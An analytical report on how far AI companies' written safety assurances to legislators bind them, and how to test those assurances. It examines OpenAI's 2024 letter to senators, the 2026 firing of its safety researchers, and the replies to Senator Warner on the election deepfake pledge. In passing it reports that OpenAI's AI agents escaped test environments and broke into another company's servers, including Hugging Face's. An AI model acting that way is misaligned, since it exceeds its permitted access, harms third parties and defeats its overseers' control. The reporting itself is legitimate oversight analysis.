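# What AI Companies' Written Answers to Legislators Reveal About Their Safeguards

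## What lawmakers can ask, and what a company risks by its answer

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress, British parliamentarians and regulators in several countries have written to AI companies to ask what they do to keep their systems safe. A typical letter has numbered questions and a deadline. Some companies answer in writing, others point to a document already on their website, and in some cases no answer becomes public. The letters and replies are a patchy record of what the industry told governments about its precautions. Some answers can be compared with what happened later.

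Outsiders can check some answers but not others. Suppose a senator asks two companies how they test a new model before release. The first replies that safety is at the heart of its work and that its models undergo rigorous testing. No one could prove this false, because "rigorous" has no agreed minimum. The second names an outside laboratory and says the laboratory had the model from 3 to 21 March, tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and published the results on 2 April. Anyone can check this by calling the laboratory.

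Both replies are attestations, meaning written statements by a company, sworn or unsworn, that a safeguard exists or works, or that the company will keep it. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system, such as a filter that blocks requests for bomb recipes, the security of a data centre, or a hotline for worried staff. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

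Companies constantly refer to safety frameworks and model cards in their replies. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. For example, it might require stronger security around a model's weights once the model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to copy the model. A model card is a developer's published account of one model's abilities, tests and limits. Developers call the longer versions system cards.

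### Who can compel an answer

A senator or representative who writes alone can ask for any information but cannot compel an answer. Individual members may investigate on their own initiative, according to the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. But without the backing of a committee or the full chamber, they generally cannot issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony. The U.S. Department of Justice takes the same view of letters from individual members to federal agencies. It holds that an agency may respond at its discretion, and that neither a subpoena nor contempt proceedings can enforce the request. A private company is hardly under a stronger duty to respond than an agency. But a company that doesn't answer takes a political risk, because a senator can slow down a bill it wants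 or tell reporters that it did not answer.

A letter signed by more lawmakers gets more publicity but has no more legal force. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed two letters to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that they wanted to know how the companies' AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. OpenAI got 23 questions and a deadline of 24 August, which it could miss without breaking any law. One statute gives seven members of the House oversight committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, a right to information, but only from federal agencies.

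The House Democrats also wanted the chief executives to testify under oath. Committees hold the formal power to compel this, although the headline on Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, said that only Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, could make it happen, which may be right politically. House and Senate rules let every standing committee and subcommittee subpoena witnesses and documents. In most House committees the chair can now do so alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, who leads the minority party's side. In the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations let the chair act without the ranking member's consent. So a House chair who writes to an AI company can usually follow up with a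 subpoena alone, while most Senate chairs would need the ranking member's agreement.

Even a committee chair's first letter is normally a request. Committees prefer voluntary cooperation because it is quicker, and many recipients comply at least in part. But as the Supreme Court noted long ago, "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete".

A company that thinks a subpoena is improper generally cannot ask a court to strike it down in advance. It has to refuse, risk a contempt citation or a lawsuit, and raise its objection then. In a criminal contempt case, the committee reports the refusal, and the House or Senate certifies it to a US attorney. Wilful refusal is a misdemeanour, with a substantial fine and up to a year in prison. But the executive branch controls the prosecution, and a conviction does not necessarily produce the documents. A civil suit is a better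 way to get them, because a judge orders the company to comply and defying that order is contempt of court. A statute allows the Senate to bring such suits. The House has done so successfully without one, on less settled legal ground. Each chamber also has an old power to arrest and detain a defiant witness, which neither appears to have used since the 1930s.

After an incident, a company may well have its lawyers run the internal investigation, and it is then likely to cite attorney-client privilege if asked for the results. Committees have long held that they can accept or reject such a claim, weighing their need for the information against the harm disclosure would cause. But they tend to give valid claims substantial weight, and a non-binding remark by the Supreme Court in 2020 left some doubt about whether they may reject one at all.

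Regulators can also compel companies to provide information. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Written questions after a hearing fall between a letter and testimony. After a witness appears, members send further questions through the committee, which staff call "questions for the record". The company answers in writing, and the committee usually prints the answers with the transcript. A witness who leaves a question unanswered is not in contempt unless the committee follows up with a subpoena. The format suits technical matters, since an executive is unlikely to know test results from memory. It also gives the company's lawyers time to review every sentence. For agency witnesses, the Congressional Research Service suggests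 sending detailed questions before the hearing instead, partly because that leaves less room for vague or evasive replies.

### What a false answer can cost

Three federal crimes deal with deceiving Congress, and an ordinary letter can slip past each of them.

Perjury under 18 U.S.C. 1621 requires a statement "under oath or penalty of perjury" (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The falsehood must be wilful and material, meaning relevant to the matter in hand. A committee must also have a quorum present when the witness makes the false statement, normally two members in the House and one in the Senate. Most statements to committees are unsworn, even at hearings. A reply that a company emails to a senator's office involves neither an oath nor a quorum, and written answers to post-hearing questions are hard to bring under the statute for the same reason. A lawmaker could ask the company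 to sign its letter under penalty of perjury, which would make it at least arguable that the statute applies.

A person can commit obstruction under 18 U.S.C. 1505 without being under oath. The statute applies to anyone who "corruptly" obstructs an inquiry by either chamber of Congress or one of its committees. Its definition of "corruptly" includes making misleading statements and withholding documents, so a letter might qualify even if every sentence in it were literally true. But the inquiry must be by a chamber or committee, and Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Rules Obstruction of Office of Congressional Ethics Not a Crime* (2020) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington read this requirement strictly. The government had prosecuted a congressional aide over dealings with the Office of Congressional Ethics, and the court held that the statute did not apply because that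 body is an office of Congress, not a committee. The statute probably doesn't cover an inquiry by one senator's staff either, since they are even less like a committee.

The law most likely to matter for a company's letter is the general false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, which the Congressional Research Service summarises in *False Statements and Perjury* (2024). It punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, sworn or unsworn, in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. A company cannot be imprisoned, but an executive or lawyer who knew the statement was false could face the prison term.

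The statute has a large exception for Congress, and the law's history explains the exception's scope. In 1995 the Supreme Court held in *Hubbard v. United States* that the old version did not cover false statements to courts, and lawyers widely read the ruling as excluding statements to Congress too. The Senate then passed a bill that would have covered any false statement to any part of Congress, including individual members' offices. The House wanted a much narrower bill. In its report *Government Accountability Act of 1996* (1996), the House Judiciary Committee warned that a blanket rule would cover constituents' letters and discourage people from giving Congress information. The committee also rejected the argument that prosecutors would use a broad law with restraint.

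Congress reached a compromise in the *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996*. Under that compromise, now subsection (c), section 1001 applies to only two categories of legislative matters. Subsection (c)(1) covers administrative matters, such as claims for payment and documents that a law or rule requires someone to submit to Congress. Subsection (c)(2) covers an "investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, consistent with the rules of the House or Senate.

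In the most common AI exchange, one senator writes to a company and the company sends an unsworn reply. If the company knows that a sentence in the reply is false, the administrative category still doesn't apply, because no law required the reply. That leaves (c)(2), and the bill's sponsors were fairly clear about its limits. Senator Arlen Specter told the Senate that section 1001 "will not apply to statements made to individual members" who are acting outside a committee or subcommittee investigation or review (Congressional Record, 1996).

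A prosecutor could argue that a senator's office reviewing AI safety is an "office" of Congress conducting a review. The bargaining history weighs against that reading, because the Senate asked to include members' offices and then dropped the request. Specter's examples of the bodies covered were the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Budget Office, which are institutions separate from any member's office.

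Section 1001 probably does not cover a company's answer to a senator's letter even if the senator also sits on a committee that is already investigating the same subject. In November 2001, weeks after someone posted anthrax to a senator, a Capitol Police officer left a small pile of white powder at a security post with a note inviting colleagues to inhale it. The officer called it a joke and said the powder was Equal, an artificial sweetener. A jury convicted the officer under section 1001. Writing for the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. Pickett*, Judge Sentelle (2004) threw out the conviction because the government had neither charged nor proved that the officer made the statement in an investigation or review. Neither the inquiry that the note set off nor the anthrax investigation already under way counted, because a statement has to be made *in* an investigation, not just at the same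 time and on the same subject.

A lone senator's letter therefore very probably falls outside section 1001, and a company that lied in its reply would face little risk of prosecution. A court could give the floor speeches less weight than this analysis does, since they are not part of the statute, but the text, history and case law all favor this reading.

The legal position changes when a committee chair writes. Specter wanted "review" to cover all committee oversight, including inquiries into current policy and proposals for new law. Representative Bill McCollum, who managed the bill in the House, gave a narrower account in the Congressional Record (1996). He said that a chair ordinarily initiates a review, and that the term excludes routine fact-gathering and miscellaneous inquiries by committee or personal staff. A chair's letter that names an inquiry within the committee's jurisdiction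 counts as a review under both accounts. They differ on written questions after a hearing about a proposed AI bill. Specter's definition would cover the answers, while McCollum wanted people to be able to give unsworn testimony and advocate for legislation without fear of prosecution. A ranking member's letter on committee paper carries less authority than it appears to, because the U.S. Department of Justice holds that ranking members have no oversight authority unless the chamber or committee delegates it.

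None of these limits applies to a company answering a federal regulator. The U.S. Department of Justice told prosecutors in archived guidance, *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001*, to treat every statement within the executive branch's jurisdiction as covered, whether oral or written, sworn or unsworn. A false statement could therefore be a felony in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission but no crime in a letter to a senator. Some newer AI disclosure laws add their own penalties.

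A congressional committee can refer a suspected lie to the Justice Department, but the department decides whether to bring charges. CBS News' *2 ex-FBI officials charged with lying to Congress* reported that in October 2026 the department charged two former senior FBI officials over their statements about the bureau's Hunter Biden investigations. That case is politically contentious and involves government officials, so it is a poor guide to how the department would treat an AI company's letter about its testing.

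Section 1001 gives companies an awkward incentive to answer vaguely. It punishes knowing, material falsehoods of fact, and Specter said expressly that it would not apply to opinion or argument. Whenever a committee is involved, a company therefore takes on some legal risk by giving dates, numbers and names, but none by writing about its deep commitment to safety.

### Five kinds of sentence

Most replies mix several kinds of sentence, sometimes within one paragraph, and readers need to treat each kind differently. The examples here are invented.

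- A description of practice: "Our security team reviews every request for access to model weights." It concerns what the company does now. Staff would know whether it is true, and an auditor with the access logs could find out.
- A measured fact: "In our March test the model refused 97 per cent of 2,000 requests for help with weapons." Someone with the same model and the same requests could repeat the measurement.
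- A promise: "We will give outside testers access before our next release." Nobody can call it false on the day the company makes it, unless the company already intends to break it. It becomes testable when the next release comes.
- A pointer to a published document: "Our approach is described in our safety framework, available on our website." The reader can check at once that the document exists. Whether it answers the question is another matter, and the company may revise it later, so the date of the version counts.
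- A refusal: "For security reasons we do not discuss the details of our monitoring." It gives little away, but it tells the lawmaker which question to put in a subpoena.

Silence is harder to classify than any of these. When no reply is public, the company may have sent nothing, sent a full reply that the senator's office never published, or answered in a private briefing. Outsiders cannot tell these apart, so concluding that a company gave no reply requires further evidence, such as a statement from the lawmaker who asked.

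### Five tests for an attestation

Five questions are enough to separate a strong attestation from a weak one.

1. Is the claim specific? It should say which models, which safeguard and what period, so that some possible finding would show it to be false.
2. Who could observe whether it is true? For a filter in a public chatbot, any user could. For weight security it may be a dozen employees.
3. Has anyone independent looked? The ability to check is worth little if nobody has used it, or if the only people who did needed the company's permission to publish.
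4. What does a false answer cost? This depends mostly on who asked and whether the company swore to the answer. A letter to a lone senator costs least.
5. Can the company change the practice without telling anyone? An answer that was true in May may be false by October, with nobody outside the company any the wiser.

An invented but typical reply to a senator might read, "Before every major release, outside experts test our models for dangerous capabilities." This is better than a statement of values, but it is only partly specific. Although "every" is strong, "major" lets the company decide afterwards which releases counted, and the reply leaves open who the experts are, how long they had and what they tested for. The experts and some employees could tell whether the reply is true, but the senator could not without knowing who the experts were. If the experts signed confidentiality agreements,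 the public learns nothing from the outside testing. A false reply would embarrass the company but very probably not lead to prosecution. The company could also stop the practice next year by calling its next model a minor update.

The company could fix most of this by adding a few details to its answer. It could name the laboratory and commit to giving it 20 working days with every model before public release. It could also say that the laboratory may publish without the company's approval, and that the company will write to the committee within 30 days if the arrangement ends. The senator could then call the laboratory, and the laboratory could publicly contradict the company. The answer still wouldn't establish whether the laboratory tested the same model the company released.

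## OpenAI's 2024 reply to senators on computing power, staff agreements and testing

On 22 July 2024, five US senators sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, twelve questions about how the company tested its models and treated its staff. OpenAI replied nine days later, ahead of the 13 August deadline. Its public reply contains three assurances that outsiders can at least partly check against the record. OpenAI wrote that it was keeping a promise to devote 20 per cent of certain computing power to safety, had ended the contract terms that kept former staff quiet, and was arranging to give a US government institute early access to its next model.

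Brian Schatz led the letter (US Senate, 2024). Three fellow Democrats, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, also signed it, as did Angus King, an independent. They wrote after a series of press reports in which current and former employees accused OpenAI of rushing its safety work and silencing critics. None of the five signed on behalf of a committee, so the federal law against false statements very probably did not cover OpenAI's reply.

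Some of the questions were hard to answer with generalities. The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its 20 per cent promise and, if not, what the real percentage was. They also asked whether OpenAI protected whistleblowers itself, as it requires its suppliers to do.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the reply on 31 July, and the *Washington Post* published it online. Altman posted a much shorter version with the same three assurances on X the next day, according to LatestLY (2024).

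Two more letters followed quickly. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote on 1 August as ranking member of the Budget Committee, after staff had twice asked OpenAI for records in July. He asked for copies of OpenAI's revised staff agreements. He also asked how often since 2023 employees had requested the company's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed.

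A week later Warren and Trahan (2024), a Democratic senator and a Democratic member of the House, sent questions about specific claims in Kwon's reply. Kwon had written that since March 2024 staff could raise concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line". Warren and Trahan asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. Kwon had also cited a staff handbook that banned retaliation, and they asked for every version since January 2022. Requesting numbers and documents is a good way to follow up a vague answer, because OpenAI either had them or didn't. The two letters don't show whether OpenAI answered.

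### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Compute means time on the specialised chips that train and run models. Safety researchers need it for experiments and compete for it with product teams.

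A year later, Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had promised AI safety a minimum of one-fifth of the computing power it "had secured", to be used over several years, with no end date. The original commitment was to use the computing power over four years for work on controlling superintelligent systems. AI safety in general is a broader purpose that could include a lot of ordinary product work, such as training ChatGPT to refuse requests for bomb recipes.

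Kwon added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, "not just" one team. This claim is more debatable, because the 2023 announcement introduced the new team and the computing power in the same sentence, which made it natural to assume that the computing power was for the team. But the announcement also said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so Kwon's reading is defensible, though convenient for OpenAI. Two months before Kwon's reply, Kahn (2024) reported in *Fortune*, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got the computing resources it was promised, according to people familiar with its work. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* noted that Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, also said OpenAI had not kept the commitment.

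The most important detail is what the 20 per cent is a percentage of. The senators asked about 20 per cent of OpenAI's "computing resources", which sounds like a fifth of all its computing power. Kwon's words "had secured" limited the commitment to a fifth of the smaller amount OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but this is easy to miss. NDTV (2024) reported that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20 per cent of its computing resources, and The Decoder reported much the same.

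Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, for a total of 4,000.

| Reading of the promise | Calculation | Units for safety | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the first year's capacity, spent once | 20% of 100 | 20 | 0.5% |
| That same amount every year | 4 × 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 20% of 4,000 | 800 | 20% |

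Under the most generous reading, safety work gets forty times as much computing power as under the least generous. The 2023 wording fits the least generous reading best, because "to date" means the share is calculated from the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and the four years are the period for using it. A company could keep that promise by using five units a year, which in the fourth year would be less than 0.2 per cent of its capacity.

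Even "secured" is unclear, since a company might count chips it has ordered but not received. If the invented company had signed contracts for its first two years of capacity, the base would be 400 units and the safety share 80. If it had signed for all four years, the share would be 800, and the least and most generous readings would give the same total.

An auditor could settle the matter with a few internal records:

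- OpenAI's contracts and chip inventory as they stood in July 2023 would fix the base.
- Memos or minutes from the time when executives approved the promise would show which reading they had in mind.
- Logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips, broken down by year and project, would show how much computing power safety work used.
- A list of the projects that OpenAI counts as safety would show how far it stretched the word. The date of the list matters too, because someone who wrote it afterwards could make almost any total come out right.

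Suppose the invented company had logged 15, 20, 25 and 30 units of safety work in the four years, 90 in all. It would have met the one-off reading by the end of the second year. It would have missed the annual reading by only 5 units, in the first year, and fallen 710 units short of a fifth of all its computing power.

No such figures for OpenAI appear to be public. Kahn's report is the best evidence against the company, but it predates Kwon's letter and concerns one team, so it cannot show how much computing power OpenAI devoted to safety as a whole. The four years from the announcement end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still be on schedule. The senators had asked for the real percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the promise, so Kwon avoided having to give a number by writing that the company was upholding it.

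### The contracts that kept former staff quiet

A non-disparagement clause forbids someone from criticising a company. Warren and Trahan cited press reports that OpenAI's clauses lasted for life, and that departing employees who broke them would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For some, that equity could be most of their wealth.

After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then promised former employees in writing that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms.

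Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had voided the terms for all current and former employees, informed staff in May, and sent a follow-up and updated the documents in July. NDTV reported an exception for some mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. The exception may be reasonable, since legal settlements often bind both sides, but outsiders don't know how many people have such an agreement. LatestLY's summary of Altman's post does not mention the exception.

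Kwon's answer about share sales was less complete. OpenAI was a private company, so employees could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They depended on tender offers, occasional events in which the company lets staff sell shares to investors. The senators asked whether OpenAI would give up any power to exclude its critics from these sales. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so. This does not answer the question, because a critic could keep every share and still be unable to sell any. His reply is not evidence that OpenAI excluded anyone, but a former employee considering speaking to a journalist would have wanted a plain answer.

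Ending the non-disparagement terms did not solve the separate problem of confidentiality terms. OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, alleging among other things that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Kwon pointed out that the handbook allowed employees to report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan then asked which document governed if the handbook and an employment agreement conflicted. It was a good question, because an employee who cannot tell which document governs will probably say nothing.

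### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in.

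OpenAI says the three broke its rules on information. It first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quoted the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not publish the details. An employer can have proper reasons to withhold them, such as the privacy of the people concerned or the risk of a lawsuit, but outsiders then have little evidence for judging OpenAI's account.

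The researchers published their own account on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their individual explanations differ:

- Korbak said that OpenAI gave the reason only verbally, and that it was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said.
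- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email. By Wang's account the company had granted that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. Balesni said that senior people knew of this work, and that he took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

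They also denied leaking information to the press about a new OpenAI model that was supposedly harder to monitor.

Later that month, it emerged that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Disappearing messages could be used to hide leaks, but many people use them out of habit, and the setting doesn't show what anyone wrote. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

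The two sides may disagree more about what the rules were than about what happened. OpenAI called its policies clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the breach investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Comparing a dated copy of the policy with the messages OpenAI objected to would probably show whose account is more accurate. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar gave OpenAI until 13 November to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offence. Constantin wrote before the deadline, so the article can't show whether OpenAI answered.

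If anything, the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI honoured Kwon's assurance on non-disparagement, because the three criticised the company in public about a week after losing their jobs and mentioned no threat to their equity in their letter. It does not show that the handbook's promise about government agencies was false, since METR and Redwood are private organisations.

Whether OpenAI broke its ban on retaliation is harder to judge. It did if it used the information rules as a pretext to remove people who had pressed it on safety, but not if it dismissed the three for careless handling of secrets. Public evidence does not establish which happened. It would help to know whether OpenAI had excused the same conduct in other employees. Even proof of a pretext in 2026 would not mean that Kwon's description of the handbook was false when he wrote it in 2024.

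The dismissals expose a limit of the 2024 reply that was easy to miss at the time. Kwon's assurances covered criticism of the company and reports to government agencies. But much of the staff's safety work in 2026 depended on how freely they could talk to outside experts, which the passages Warren and Trahan cited do not address. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the firings show AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That overstates the case a little, since METR published a detailed report on the breach, though it could do so only because OpenAI had given it access. The researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups. If they are right that colleagues are now afraid to speak, the firings have done harm, whatever the reason for them.

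### Early access for government testers

OpenAI had supported outside testing in general terms before the senators wrote. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that it was vital for companies to test models internally and externally before release. Warren and Trahan quoted this testimony and also cited Microsoft's 2022 trial of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India, which took place before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke up and reporters pressed the company.

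The five senators asked whether OpenAI would commit to giving government agencies its next foundation model, the large general-purpose model that its products run on, for testing before release. Kwon did not make that commitment, but replied that OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" to give early access to the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Decoder's headline, "OpenAI gives US government early access", went further than his reply.

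The institute announced a signed agreement with OpenAI on 29 August 2024, covering access to major new models before and after their release. In December, the institute and its British counterpart published a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI therefore did what Kwon had said it was working towards, at least for o1.

Early access can still achieve little if testers get a model three days before launch, because they may find a serious problem and have no time to explain it. Warren and Trahan asked whether the institute could delay or halt a release, a much greater power than early access. According to Kwon, OpenAI's own "Deployment Safety Board" would approve the release of models "above a certain capability threshold". Warren and Trahan also asked what that threshold was and how the board would reach its decisions.

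### How the assurances score

The five tests for an attestation give quite different results for the three.

| Test | 20% of computing power | End of non-disparagement terms | Early access for the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | Partly. It has a number, but the base and the meaning of "safety" are unclear | Mostly. It covers all current and former staff, with an exception for some mutual agreements | Weak in July 2024, with no date or length of access. Better once the agreement existed |
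| Who could observe it? | A few employees with allocation records | Anyone who holds one of the agreements or notices | Staff at OpenAI and the institute |
| Has anyone independent looked? | No public audit | Journalists saw the May notice. No public audit of the agreements | Yes, for at least one model |
| What would a false answer cost? | Bad publicity, very probably no prosecution | The same, and former staff could probably use the notice in court | The same, and the institute could contradict OpenAI |
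| Could OpenAI change it quietly? | Yes, easily | Hardly for people who already hold a notice. New staff would see new terms | Partly. The institute would notice, but the public might not |

The computing promise is the hardest of the three to check, even though it is the only one with a number in it. The assurance on staff agreements is the easiest to check, but Kwon's letter contributes little to that. It is checkable mainly because OpenAI had already made the promise in writing to the former employees, who had good reason to keep a copy.

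## The 2024 election deepfake pledge and the replies Senator Warner collected

Two months before Senator Mark Warner joined the letter to OpenAI, he sent nine questions to 26 technology companies that had publicly pledged in February 2024 to act against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. He wanted to know what they had done since. His office published 20 replies.

### What the companies promised

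The companies announced the pledge, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024), on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on foreign policy and defence. According to the accord, more than 40 countries were due to vote that year. The companies were mainly worried about deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people. A few weeks before the announcement, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice had told people in New Hampshire not to vote, and Warner cited the incident in a later letter.

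PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported that 20 companies signed at the launch. The number later rose to 27. The signatories included AI developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Stability AI, and the social platforms TikTok, X, Snap and LinkedIn. Others, such as the chip designer Arm and the security firm McAfee, had less obvious roles.

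They made eight commitments, which the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) summarises. In brief, companies would:

1. develop tools, such as watermarks, that show whether content is authentic or AI-generated
2. assess their AI models for election risks
3. detect deceptive election content on their platforms
4. respond to it, for example with labels
5. share methods and tools across the industry
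6. tell the public about their policies and their work
7. work with civil society groups and outside experts
8. help the public recognise such content.

The accord's wording gave companies wide discretion. They promised only to seek to detect deceptive content, so a company that looked and found none would still have kept its promise. The accord introduced many of the concrete measures with phrases like "this might include". The companies also agreed on no common metrics and gave no outsider the right to audit them.

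### Nine questions and a ten-day deadline

Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote on 14 May and asked for answers by 24 May. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024) reproduces the letter. He wrote that he was "interested in learning more" and named no committee inquiry, so it is doubtful that the federal false-statements law covered the replies, even though they went to a committee chair.

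Warner's first question was about content credentials, signed data attached to a file that record how someone made or edited it. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the standard for them. Warner also asked about public education, help for journalists, contact with candidates and election officials, detection tools, and ways for victims of impersonation to complain.

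Most of Warner's questions were open-ended, and a company asked what steps it is taking can always list some. But two questions called for definite answers. Warner asked for the engagement rate of the companies' education campaigns so far, and he asked platforms whether they would commit to a common database of content that broke their rules.

### Who answered

The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024) lists 20 replies and names four companies that sent none: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. Microsoft's reply also covered the other two recipients, its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub, so 20 of 24 separate companies answered.

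Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) counted only 19 replies, and so did MeriTalk. Both counts omit ElevenLabs, a maker of voice-cloning software, whose reply is dated 8 August, the day after Warner published the others. Gen and Inflection never appeared on Warner's list of replies, but both later answered the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, when it asked the signatories about their progress that winter.

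### What six of the replies contain

Six of the 20 replies came from companies with some of the widest reach: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Isakowitz (2024) signed for Google, Makanju (2024) for OpenAI and Fernández (2024) for X. Executives also signed the replies from Microsoft, Meta (2024) and TikTok (2024). Of the five dated replies, only TikTok's met the deadline.

| Reply | Date in 2024 | Figures? | Measure clearly older than the pledge | New measure with a date |
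|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isakowitz for Google | 3 June | Yes | Disclosure rule for election ads, 2023 | YouTube disclosure rule, mid-March |
| Meta | 11 June | Yes | Public archive of political ads, 2018 | None in the text, though a link leads to an April announcement |
| Microsoft | Undated, probably May | Yes, mainly a forecast | Media-literacy partnerships, 2023 | Secure camera tool with Truepic, April |
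| Makanju for OpenAI | 29 May | No | Unclear | None |
| TikTok | 24 May | Yes | Labelling rule, over a year old | Wider automatic labelling, May |
| Fernández for X | 7 June | Yes | User-written corrections, running in 2023 | None |

Five of the six companies gave figures, but none said how much deceptive AI election content it had found or removed. Meta wrote that it had invested more than $20 billion in safety and security. That total goes back to 2016 and covers far more than AI or elections. Microsoft expected to brief nearly a thousand people from political parties and campaigns by November in "hundreds of sessions", or about five people per session at most.

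X's figures are the easiest to check because outside researchers can recount them from data the company publishes. Fernández spent much of the letter on Community Notes, a feature that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. About 3,500 notes on images and videos had appeared on more than 331,000 posts. The notes cover old war footage and video-game clips as well as deepfakes, so the figures don't measure AI deception. Fernández also wrote that X was working on a way for users to label AI-generated posts, but gave no date.

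OpenAI's reply contains no performance figures. Makanju wrote that a tool for recognising images from DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, had shown "high accuracy" in internal tests. She also listed weaknesses, including trouble telling DALL·E 3 images from those of other AI models. OpenAI had invited outside researchers to apply to test the tool, but the reply gave them no accuracy figure to confirm or refute.

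Five replies described measures that clearly predated the pledge. Google, for example, had joined C2PA's steering committee on 8 February, eight days before the Munich announcement. These measures may protect voters just as well as new ones, but they are not evidence that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI had started attaching C2PA data to DALL·E 3 images "earlier this year", which could mean before or after the pledge.

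Only Google, Microsoft and TikTok named a new measure and said when they started or announced it. They may have planned those measures before the Munich accord. Only Microsoft tied a specific new measure to the accord. It was a portal where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves on Microsoft's services, but the company didn't give the launch date.

### A specific answer and a general one

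Warner asked platforms how victims of impersonation could report it, and whether public figures had separate tools. TikTok described reporting steps that anyone with the app could have tried right away. The user holds a finger on the video, selects Report, taps Misinformation and picks a category for deepfakes and manipulated media.

Meta wrote that it encourages users to report violations "using the dedicated tools we have designed for our services". A victim reading this would learn that tools exist but not which one to use. Meta also mentioned a help centre where business accounts could report impersonation, and a security programme for candidates. That programme protects accounts against hacking, which is a different problem from fake videos. When Warner asked the same question about Meta's AI products, the company referred him back to this answer.

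Neither company said plainly whether public figures had a separate reporting tool, whereas Microsoft described its portal for candidates. TikTok's answer is still the easiest to test, because a user can confirm that the menu exists. But users cannot see how many reports moderators read or how fast they act, and Warner did not ask for those numbers.

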